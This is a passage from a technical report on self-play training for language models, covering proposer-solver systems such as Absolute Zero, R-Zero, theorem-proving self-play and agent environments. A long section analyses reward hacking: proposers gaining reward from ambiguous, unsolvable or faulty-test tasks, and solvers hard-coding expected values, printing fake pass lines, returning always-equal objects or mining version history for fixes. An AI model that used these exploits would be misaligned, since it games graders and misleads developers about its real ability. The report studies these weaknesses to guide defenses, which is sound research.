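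In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. The grader runs the program on the solver's input and checks whether the result is 8, so the lists [3, 5] and [8] both pass, though neither is the original input.

In induction, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes an existing program and writes several new inputs and a short description, such as "add up the different numbers in the list". Python computes the outputs. Suppose there are four pairs: [1, 4] gives 5, [2, 2, 6] gives 8, [7, 7, 7] gives 7, and an empty list gives 0. The solver sees the description and the first two pairs, and the grader tests its program on all four. A function that memorised the first two pairs would fail on [7, 7, 7], unlike the hard-coded answers in the earlier date example, which passed.

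### The executor and the task buffer

The Python executor also filters the proposed tasks. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, or use certain packages, such as those that could damage files. It then runs each remaining program a second time and rejects it if the output changes, because a program with random output has no fixed answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that feedback from real execution helps prevent the hacking that occurs when a neural network assigns the reward, although these checks also have gaps.

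Valid triplets go into a buffer. The buffer starts with a single function that returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model writes the rest of the initial set. During training, every valid new task joins the buffer, whatever reward it earned. The proposer is given a few past tasks each time, with an instruction to write something different. The buffer also supplies the programs for induction tasks, and its old tasks fill the batch when the proposer writes too few valid new ones.

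Each training step uses a batch of 64 for each combination of role and task type, or 384 in total. To calculate advantages, the method compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, whereas GRPO compares it with other rollouts on the same task. If 60 per cent of deduction attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +0.82, however hard the task was. A lone exploit on a very hard task therefore doesn't get the inflated advantage it would under GRPO. Tasks that the solver always passes also continue to contribute to the updates.

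### The proposer's reward

To score a proposed task, the system has the solver attempt it several times and measures the pass rate. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the proposer earns 0. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the pass rate. The proposer therefore earns more for tasks the solver rarely passes than for those it passes half the time. One pass in eight attempts earns 0.875, and four in eight earns 0.5.

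However, a very hard task will often fail every attempt and earn nothing. If the true chance of passing is p and the solver makes n attempts, the average reward works out as

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The table gives both figures for eight attempts, assuming that the solver passes only by honest work.

| Honest solve rate | 1 minus the solve rate | Average reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (once in 64) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
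| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The proposer's average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26 per cent, close to the LessWrong proposal of tasks that the model passes about once in four tries. The peak falls to 17 per cent with 16 attempts per task and to 6 per cent with 64, so making more attempts to measure the solve rate precisely also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks. In the three-behaviour model, honest solutions gain on a rare exploit more slowly at these solve rates than at 50 per cent.

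### Results, and how much the proposer contributed

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The combined average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in their comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training task was about code.

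Bigger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for the 3B coder model and 13.2 for the 14B one. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on curated mathematics problems.

These scores don't show whether the proposer's reward contributed much to them. To find out, the researchers trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B several times, removing one part of the method each time.

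| Version | Combined average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |
| No past tasks in the proposer's prompt | 43.8 |
| No training in the proposer role | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

Without training for the proposer role, the 7-point gain shrank by only 1.4 points. Removing either the past examples or two of the three task types reduced it more, so variety seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty. The proposer and solver share weights, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned, even without training for its own role.

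*CompassPlay* (2026), which uses the same setup, found something similar with the 7B coder model. A single run without proposer training averaged 48.0 per cent on mathematics, compared with 47.7 per cent for three runs of the full method. On coding, it averaged 55.0 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent. A model that simply writes varied programs when prompted can therefore provide most of the benefit of Absolute Zero's curriculum, at least for 200 steps.

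### Harder tasks and narrower answers

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (October 2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi examined how Absolute Zero changes over training. They took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of a run and had two versions of the 7B coder model, one from before self-play and one from after, each answer every task eight times. Tasks from later stages had lower solve rates and longer answers, so the proposer wrote harder tasks as training went on.

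At the same time, the model's entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and a model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time. This threatens the supply of frontier tasks, which the solver passes only sometimes, because a solver that keeps giving the same answer to a task will always pass it or always fail it. Entropy stayed higher in a 3B run where the proposer received no updates.

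Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a solve rate of one half:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A task that the solver passes half the time now earns 1, and one that it passes a quarter of the time earns 0.5. The change made little difference to entropy and reduced final validation accuracy by 2 per cent. This small drop doesn't support the idea that a 50 per cent target is best for performance. The experiment didn't measure the effect on reward hacking, where the theory favours a 50 per cent target.

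They also compared the model trained by self-play with the original model, giving each k tries at every benchmark problem and counting a problem as solved if any try was correct. The self-play model did better with few tries, but with many tries the original caught up and moved slightly ahead, although that lead was not statistically significant. Self-play had apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

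Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model assigns no probability. This is a weak limit, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. In practice, self-play is limited by whether the model ever produces a correct solution during training, and easier tasks along the way could make that more likely.

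### R-Zero: questions without an executor

Absolute Zero works only for tasks whose answers a program can compute. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to mathematics questions in ordinary language. It alternated between training two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver.

The proposer trains first, while the solver's weights stay fixed. The solver answers each proposed question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer. The proposer's reward uses the formula that peaks when p is one half, except that p is now the share of answers that match the reference answer. Agreement is only a rough guide to correctness, because the most common answer may be wrong. To keep the questions varied, the system also penalizes similar ones. If a tenth of the questions in a batch resemble one another, each of them loses 0.1 from its reward.

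Then the proposer's weights stay fixed while the solver learns. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, and the cycle repeats.

The project page for *R-Zero* gives the average mathematics score after each cycle.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
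| Solver trained on an untrained proposer's questions | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| First cycle | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Second cycle | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Third cycle | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. In the first cycle, it added 3.7 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger one. But more than three quarters of the total gain came in that cycle. Variety mattered again, since removing the similarity penalty lowered the 4B model's final score by 3.3 points.

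When Huang and colleagues continued past the third cycle, performance eventually fell at every model size they tested. The smallest model (0.6B parameters) peaked after one cycle, and the 4B model after three. Larger models lasted longer, but three cycles are only 45 solver training steps. Performance may have fallen partly because the voted answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that 79 per cent were correct in the first cycle, and fewer after that.

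*R-Diverse* (2026) offers another explanation: the questions are less varied than they look. R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat the same kinds of question in later cycles. Questions that are worded differently can also require the same reasoning. The proposer may therefore keep the measured solve rate near one half while its questions teach the solver little that is new.

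Adding some human examples helps. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer up to five human examples at a time and also trained the solver on such examples. They drew these from a pool of 1 or 5 per cent of a 232,000-question dataset. With the 5 per cent pool, the 8B model averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero, and its performance levelled off later than R-Zero's. Training on the whole dataset gave about the same average, 56.0. The 5 per cent pool contains about 11,600 questions that someone must supply, so this is no longer training without data.

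### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

The runs described so far are short. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* to see whether it would keep working. They used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof, and a 7B model already trained to write such proofs. The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323.

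In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler related one for practice. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by 1 minus the solve rate. The reward is zero if the solver never proves the practice theorem, or if the practice theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch.

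The solver was still proving new theorems late in the run. By the end, it had proved more theorems than a larger 671B model could prove in four tries each, but the solver had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had learned from them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison. A curve fitted to the results predicts that self-play would eventually prove 7 per cent more theorems than this baseline.

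Ordinary training left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10 per cent of these in 8 million. The comparison is uneven because self-play had twice as many attempts, but it suggests that practice tasks can help a model find some solutions that direct training doesn't. Chae and colleagues' finding that self-play stays within the original model's abilities may therefore be partly a result of short runs.

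### What stops the supply of useful tasks

In one ablation, Bailey and colleagues left the proposer untrained. The solver mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, and the number of useful practice theorems fell over time. This is the same saturation that occurs with a fixed dataset, except that here the tasks were generated. Absolute Zero lost only a little performance when its proposer was untrained, but 200 steps may be too few for this effect to appear.

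When the proposer trained without the guide, it produced more practice theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but more than 80 per cent had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its claims is true, so adding claims may be an easy way to adjust the difficulty without any new mathematics.

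Bailey and colleagues describe this as the proposer hacking its reward. The solver's proofs were still valid, but a task with the right solve rate was not always a useful one. The damage to the final result was modest. The fitted curves predict that the solver would eventually prove 65.5 per cent of the theorems without the guide and 67.1 per cent with it, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

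A further test also removed the link to unproved theorems. The proposer worked from a fixed prompt, and its reward depended only on the solve rate, much as in Absolute Zero. It wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training. Absolute Zero's proposer sees past tasks, so it might have done better than this version.

The supply of useful tasks can also run out when the solver's entropy collapses. This happened with CISPO, which compares rollouts in groups as GRPO does. Nearly every practice theorem then had a solve rate of 0 or 1, so the proposer received almost no reward and stopped learning. The main runs avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved at most half the time.

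Tasks that teach no new mathematics might still reduce reward hacking. In the shared-habit calculation, a pointless task that the model solves honestly counts as much as a useful one. But a model might learn to work honestly on oddly padded theorems and not on ordinary tasks, and none of these self-play experiments measured whether the habit carries over.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat the same problem mathematically. They represent theorems as points in a network and prove, under assumptions including that the network is well connected, that a proposer taking random steps between neighbouring theorems can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. To steer the proposer away from needlessly complicated theorems, they add a measure of how varied its output is.

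### CompassPlay: rewarding a task for its effect on the solver

*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help. Its authors choose a few reference problems that represent what the solver should get better at. For each proposed task, the system calculates a gradient, which describes how changing each of the solver's parameters would affect its error on that task. It then compares this with the gradient for the reference problems. For a small training step of size η, the error on the reference problems falls by approximately

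η × (g · g_ref)

where g is the gradient for the task and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems. This product also grows when g is merely large, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if training on the task would move the solver in exactly the direction that helps on the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Only tasks that the solver passes sometimes, but not always, are eligible.

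For coding self-play, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs of 200 steps with the 7B coder model, the new reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics difference could easily be chance, because scores varied a lot between runs and its standard error is about 1.8 points. The standard error for coding is only 0.4. The gradient calculations increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. After 69 GPU-hours each, the new reward's advantage was about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

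A second experiment, using Bailey and colleagues' theorems, exposed a weakness in the new reward. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, with its proof as the reference. The best way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible practice theorems were near copies, many with only the names changed.

*CompassPlay* cut copying to below 0.5 per cent by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differs from the original. With this correction, it reached 2,010 proved theorems in 93 rounds, whereas training with the difficulty reward took 150. By round 150, *CompassPlay* had proved 2,031, only 21 more, and each method was run once.

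Even the version that mostly produced copies proved slightly more theorems on average than the one with the difficulty reward. If the difference isn't due to chance, the tasks selected for difficulty added little beyond practice on old theorems.

### Length of run and model size

Bailey and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that self-play can keep producing frontier tasks over a long run, but it covers only one 7B model in one field. It also relied on the 3,323 theorems, which gave the proposer something to aim for, and on the guide's instructions, which the researchers wrote after a long trial run in which they repeatedly checked the generated theorems for flaws. They expect the hardest problems to need more than a fixed guide.

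The evidence for self-play without outside material is weaker. Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps on tests that resemble its training tasks, but the 3B model had levelled off. Yu and colleagues report that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often level off quickly and may then get worse. Larger models tended to do better in both systems, which suggests that the supply of tasks might last longer with larger models, but the largest had 14 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues also expect larger models to write better tasks, but leave testing this to future work.

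In Lean, the proposer also doesn't need to write a grader, the hardest part of creating a task, because the same program checks every proof. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the proposer could write unit tests as well, which would extend the method to ordinary coding problems. A steady supply of tasks would then also depend on the quality of those tests.

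## Grader weaknesses in self-generated tasks

In self-play, the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver passes its tasks, and exploits count as passes. Suppose the proposer in Absolute Zero writes a task with no honest solution, and one of the solver's eight attempts passes with an exploit. The pass rate is 1/8, so the proposer earns 7/8, the highest reward possible with eight attempts. It would earn the same reward for a sound task that the solver solves honestly once in eight attempts.

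### The proposer's incentive

Other systems have similar incentives. *CompassPlay* describes 1 minus the solve rate as a common reward for proposers. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts this reward for an agent that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in simulated homes and phone apps, with a difficulty reward that peaks when half the attempts pass. The table shows the reward each proposer gets for a valid task, excluding Explorer-Zero's bonuses.

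| Passes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Each reward in the second column is 1.8 times the one in the first, minus 0.8, so valid tasks rank in the same order for both proposers. None of the three formulas depends on whether a pass was honest.

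Over time, the proposer's incentive depends on whether the solver can improve at the task. As the solver learns to solve a task honestly, its pass rate rises and the proposer's reward eventually disappears. The same happens if the solver masters an exploit that always works, so the proposer cannot keep getting rewarded for it.

A task that the solver passes only by luck has no such limit. If the solver must guess among four answers, it passes about a quarter of the time, however long it trains. Absolute Zero's average reward for such a task stays at 0.65, almost the maximum.

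All of this follows from the formulas, and no published experiment seems to have shown a proposer learning to write tasks that the solver passes only by using an exploit. Related problems have appeared, such as the padded theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) also warns that rewarding medium difficulty alone often leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so it rewards only tasks that pass a separate quality filter.

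### Answers computed by a program

In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answers, so a wrong answer key is unlikely, but a task with a correct answer may still not be useful. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formally describes this kind of self-play and separates the environment that computes the answer from the gate that decides which tasks enter training. Absolute Zero's gate consists of the checks for errors, banned packages and outputs that change between runs.

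The check for changing outputs runs each program only twice, so a program that returns a random integer from 0 to 3 passes a quarter of the time. But Zhao and colleagues give a reward of −1 to any proposal that fails a check. A proposer submitting such programs would receive about −0.59 per attempt on average, so the penalty discourages random programs even though the check misses some of them. Five runs would let through only 0.4 per cent of such programs, but Zhao and colleagues chose two to save compute.

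A proposer can get the same effect without randomness. Suppose a program applies a thousand rounds of complicated arithmetic to its input and returns the remainder after division by four. It runs without errors, needs no packages and always gives the same output. The solver cannot run the program, and a small model could hardly follow a thousand rounds in text, so it would have to guess. Training on such tasks might teach the solver to guess instead of working through the code.

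Induction tasks, where the solver writes the program, have a different weakness because the proposer chooses both the visible and the hidden test inputs. Suppose the original function adds up a list but returns 0 if the list has more than 100 numbers. If none of the test lists is that long, a program that leaves out this rule will pass. The system could reduce this problem by generating some of the inputs itself, but this would require extra program runs and a generator for each type of input.

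Because the grader runs the solver's code, the solver may also be able to interfere with the comparison. On ImpossibleBench, some models returned an object that would equal anything it was compared with. The same trick might work here unless the grader checks the type of the answer.

Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the message that describes an induction task. The message is meant to tell the solver which of the many functions that fit the examples to write. A proposer could instead use it to adjust the pass rate, by giving away the code when a task is too hard or misdescribing the function when the task is too easy, though neither exploit has been observed.

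### Answers chosen by majority vote

Many questions have no program that computes the answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and use the solver's most common answer as the reference, as R-Zero does. They considered having the proposer supply the answers, but it shares weights with the solver, so there was no reason to trust one over the other. The proposer earns a reward of 1 unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ.

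This worked fairly well on simple tasks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 per cent on linear equations. A control run with a reward for formatting reached 82.6 per cent on multiplication and 55.3 per cent on equations, so formatting could account for about 70 per cent of the gain on equations.

Both the solver and the proposer can exploit voting. The solver earns full reward for agreeing with itself, even on a wrong answer. The proposer can make a question seem difficult by making it ambiguous. "How many days are there from 1 January to 1 March?" has two reasonable answers, 59 and 60, because the question doesn't give the year. If the solver's answers split evenly, the proposer earns R-Zero's maximum difficulty reward, and the question passes the filter for solver training. Training then reinforces whichever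 answer wins the vote.

VentureBeat's figures for R-Zero suggested that voted answers become less accurate over successive cycles. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the validity of 200 questions from each. Invalid questions had faults such as missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions. The share of questions judged valid also fell, from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth.

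R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. An invalid question has no single correct answer, so at most about 28 per cent of the reference answers used for training in that round could have been right. The figures imply that invalid questions were about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as valid ones, probably because clear questions often produce strong agreement among answers and the filter discards such questions as too easy.

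The invalid questions also made training less effective. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.9 with the repaired questions, but only to 46.5 with the originals.

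The proposed remedy, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. The training examples come from earlier R-Zero runs, with labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the solver loses reward for rejecting valid questions. During self-play, the solver checks each new question nine times. If more than half of its responses are "INVALID", the proposer receives a negative reward and the question is not used for training.

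Over ten rounds, R-Zero's average peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 34.6, well below the starting model. R-Quest reached 51.9, but it also penalises repeated kinds of question, so the better result does not come from the validity check alone. R-Quest needs nine extra responses per question and an initial set of labels from a much stronger model. The solver's judgement determines the proposer's reward, so the proposer could still earn reward from flaws that the solver overlooks.

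### Tests written by the proposer

For coding problems, Chen and colleagues have the proposer write five unit tests. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all, and 0 otherwise.

This gives the proposer a direct reason to write a faulty test. Suppose the solver always writes correct code for a certain kind of problem. If all five tests are correct, the solver passes them all and the proposer earns nothing. If one test expects the wrong answer, the solver passes four out of five and the proposer earns 1 every time. The solver can then raise its own reward only by satisfying the faulty test, as in an impossible coding task.

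Despite this incentive, the Coder version of the same 3B model improved from 32.0 to 39.1 per cent on 123 competition problems. Faulty tests therefore did not prevent learning, but the score does not measure how many tests were faulty.

Self-play SWE-RL starts from real software, which makes tests easier to check. The proposer adds a bug to an existing codebase and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. It also writes a script that runs the tests and a parser that turns their output into a list of passes and failures. The solver sees the original versions of the removed or weakened tests and must repair the code so that they pass.

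Before accepting a bug, the system checks several conditions by running the tests:

- A minimum number of tests must pass on the original code and then fail once the bug is present.
- Some of the failing tests must pass after the proposer weakens them, which confirms that the weakening hides the bug.
- For each file that the bug changes, restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass. This shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.

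The original code passes the tests, so every accepted bug has a legitimate fix, although the current solver may be unable to find it. To limit cheating, the system also deletes the code's version history, where the solver could have found the original, and restores the test files before grading.

The tests can still be too weak. The solver can read the tests that define the bug, so it could hard-code the expected values, as in the date function that handles only two years. The solver might also be able to fool the proposer's parser. If the parser only looks for lines that mark a test as passed, the solver's program might be able to print them. The checks confirm that the parser works on the original and buggy code, but they don't test it against a solver trying to fool it.

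Wei and colleagues found that, with a plain prompt, the proposer mostly made superficial one-line changes, which taught the solver little. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and stayed above that of a model trained with human-written descriptions and tests.

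The checks take compute, since a bug that spans five files needs five test runs just to check that each file matters. The method also needs codebases with working software environments, so much of its protection against bad tests comes from code and tests that people have already written.

### Formal proofs

A proof can cover every permitted input, not just those included in a set of tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs to check programs written in Rust. A proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. A solver then writes the function, along with enough proof for Verus, an automatic checker, to confirm that it meets the specification.

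If Verus accepts the program, the program meets the specification, barring errors in Verus itself or the tools it relies on. But the specification may not express what a sensible task would require. One of Wilf and colleagues' examples asks for the largest number in a list and sets two conditions on the output:

1. No number in the list is larger than the output.
2. The output appears in the list.

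If the proposer left out the second condition, a program could always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number the data type can hold. It would meet the specification and have a valid proof without reading the list. Contradictory conditions on the input are even worse. If a specification accepts only lists that are both empty and non-empty, it accepts no lists, so every program meets it.

Wilf and colleagues' system checks that each specification is well formed and logically consistent before using it, but the check ignores the body of the function. Passing it therefore does not mean that any program could meet the specification, or that meeting it takes any work. On average, only 47.7 per cent of the distinct specifications passed. Without the check, solving would have required 2.1 times as much compute, because the solver would also have attempted the malformed ones.

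The proposer has less incentive to exploit this gap than in Absolute Zero, because it receives no reward. Wilf and colleagues instead show it earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible by the solver's pass rate, and ask for equal numbers of each. A trivial specification would usually be labelled easy and could then serve as an example for new ones. A specification that no program can meet would be labelled impossible. It would waste compute, but the solver would not learn from it, because it trains only on programs that Verus accepts.

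The proof check clearly helps. On one set of problems, the solver succeeded on 65.6 per cent of single attempts when trained with the check, compared with 31.8 per cent when trained on all its programs without checking them. These results do not show how many of the generated specifications were trivial.

Checking that specifications are meaningful would take extra work. One option is to give the solver a few useless programs, such as a function that always returns the same number, and reject any specification that one of them meets. This would catch the faulty version of the maximum task but not subtler omissions. Formal proof also works only for tasks that can be specified mathematically, which excludes much of the office work that developers now want models to do.

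Verus is reliable when it accepts a program, but it can reject a correct one when the proof is incomplete. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained only on accepted programs and avoided GRPO, which would have penalised correct programs that Verus rejected.

### Comparing final states

Explorer-Zero handles tasks where an agent acts on its surroundings, such as moving objects around a simulated house or managing someone's apps. The proposer explores first, then chooses a task and carries it out. The system saves the resulting state and resets the environment. The solver receives only the proposer's description of the task and passes if it makes the same changes.

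Every task is achievable because the proposer has already reached its final state, but the description may not give the solver enough information to reach the same state. Suppose the proposer adds four songs to a new playlist and describes the task as "make a playlist of sad songs". A solver that picks four other sad songs has followed the instruction but fails. Vague descriptions could therefore lower the pass rate to the level that gives the proposer the highest reward. The system's filter requires every app or object in the description to appear in the proposer's actions, but it doesn't require the description to include every detail the solver needs.

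The comparison can also pass a solver that did something it shouldn't have. In AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, the comparison covers only apps that the proposer both changed and mentioned in the description, so a solver that completed the task but also deleted something in another app would still pass. Comparing all the apps would catch this, but might also fail solvers for harmless differences.

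Partial credit is the larger weakness. While carrying out the task, the proposer can save intermediate states as subtasks. A solver that misses the final state still earns a reward equal to the share of subtasks it completed. If it completes all of them, it earns 1, the same as for a full success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in their mathematical analysis.

One of their published examples shows how this could happen. The task is to create a playlist and add four named songs. The proposer saved three subtasks: logging in, looking through the user's music, and creating the playlist. It saved the third before adding any songs, so the reference state for that subtask is an empty playlist. A solver that reproduced these three steps and stopped would earn the full reward without adding any songs. Capping partial credit below 1 would fix this without extra compute.

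The proposer also earns 0.3 for each subtask that isn't redundant. Four subtasks earn 1.2, more than the maximum difficulty reward of 1, so the proposer has an incentive to add unnecessary ones. In the playlist example, it counted logging in as a subtask, against its instructions, and the filter accepted it.

In AppWorld, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. To check whether this was padding, Liu and colleagues traced which of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task. A larger share of the steps contributed with the subtask reward than without it, so most of the increase does not seem to be padding.

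They also compared grading against saved states with grading by vote. In the voting version, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts became the reference. A 30B model trained this way completed 29.5 per cent of AppWorld's test tasks. When trained with an exploring proposer and saved states, but no subtasks, the model completed 45.8 per cent. Exploration may have improved the tasks as well as the grading, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grader. AppWorld's own tests determined these scores, so exploits of the training grader could not inflate them directly.

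Exploration takes a lot of compute. Each proposer update took about 500 seconds on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 200 seconds for a solver update. The environment also has to be easy to reset and its states easy to compare, which is harder to achieve with live websites than with simulated apps.

### A learned estimate of difficulty

A single solver attempt at a realistic software task written by a proposer can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced these attempts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations while the model processes the task. They trained the probe to predict which new tasks a solver would pass one to three times out of eight, using tasks the solver had already attempted. The solver's weights stayed fixed throughout.

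The probe is a second grader that the proposer can exploit, earning a high reward for tasks that the probe rates as suitable regardless of how the solver would do on them. The probes were also quite inaccurate, with balanced accuracies between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Even so, training against the probe roughly doubled the share of function-writing tasks in the target range, but it also made the tasks much more alike. With a 3B solver, about three quarters of the tasks were about sorting and ordering.

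Wolf and colleagues then trained two probes and used the lower of their scores, so that a task had to satisfy both.

| Proposer's training | In target range, 3B solver | Most common topic, 3B solver | In target range, 7B solver | Most common topic, 7B solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 32% | 5.3% | 29% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% | 12.6% | 67% |
| Two probes | 17.3% | 69% | 9.8% | 54% |

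The second probe reduced the concentration on one topic but lost some of the gain in difficulty. With the 3B solver, the drop from 74 to 69 per cent is well within the variation between runs. In a small further experiment, the researchers trained another probe using tasks that the earlier probe had wrongly scored highly. This kept most of the gain without the same loss of variety.

A proposer trained directly on the 3B solver's results reached only 14.0 per cent and needed about 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 for the single probe. The probe therefore gave a better result with less compute in this test. But its training labels come from pass rates, so a task that the solver passed once through an exploit would count as a good example, and a more accurate probe would repeat that mistake more consistently.

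### Familiar faults and a new incentive

Most of these weaknesses also occur without self-play, where a proposer can earn rewards for creating them. People write ambiguous questions and incomplete tests, and weak graders were the most common fault in the model-written terminal tasks that Yao and colleagues examined.

One complication of self-play is that the proposer and solver often are, or start from, the same model, so they are likely to share blind spots. A solver may not notice an ambiguity that the proposer also missed. Wolf and colleagues reduced this risk for mathematics questions by having two other models answer each question twice and scoring it only if all four answers agreed. This is a stricter test than one model agreeing with itself, but it requires four attempts by larger models for each question and may discard the hardest valid ones.

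Training can also make faults more common. A fixed generator produces ambiguous questions at a roughly steady rate, but a proposer that is rewarded more for ambiguous questions may learn to produce them more often. The fall in valid questions during R-Zero's training fits this explanation. However, the solver also changed between rounds, and the proposer may have lost the ability to write clear questions for other reasons. Comparing it with an untrained proposer could help separate these explanations.

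It would also help to measure false passes directly by independently checking passing answers from several stages of training. No one seems to have done this for these self-play systems. Li and colleagues come closest, but they measured whether questions were valid, not whether accepted answers were right.

Present evidence suggests that the grader faults in self-generated tasks are mostly familiar ones, with less human checking. Self-play adds an incentive to produce these faults, but the evidence for its effect is still indirect. A company that sells tasks to a developer has a similar incentive if the developer pays according to pass rates, but people at both companies can inspect the tasks before training begins.

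## Interviews and audits: tasks bought from suppliers

Outsiders can rarely inspect the tasks that AI developers buy, because suppliers seldom publish them. In early 2026, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at suppliers and AI developers about the trade, nine in calls and nine in writing. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of a good task. One researcher called it "the minimum" and gave an example of such hacking, in which a model searches a codebase's version history for the later commit containing the fix.

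The interviews describe what buyers want but not how often they get it. The closest evidence on how often they do comes from several teams' audits of public coding benchmarks, which contain similar tasks.

### What a task costs to buy and to use

Most sellers of environments are young companies. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 of them, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now compete with them and can find many workers quickly. Developers also build tasks themselves, which avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans private. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved much more of this work in-house.

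Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, and that OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall. Some of this is their own estimate. Buying continued later in 2026, when *MiMo-V2.6* listed licensed data vendors among the sources of Xiaomi's coding tasks.

Barber and Denain give these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 |
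| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

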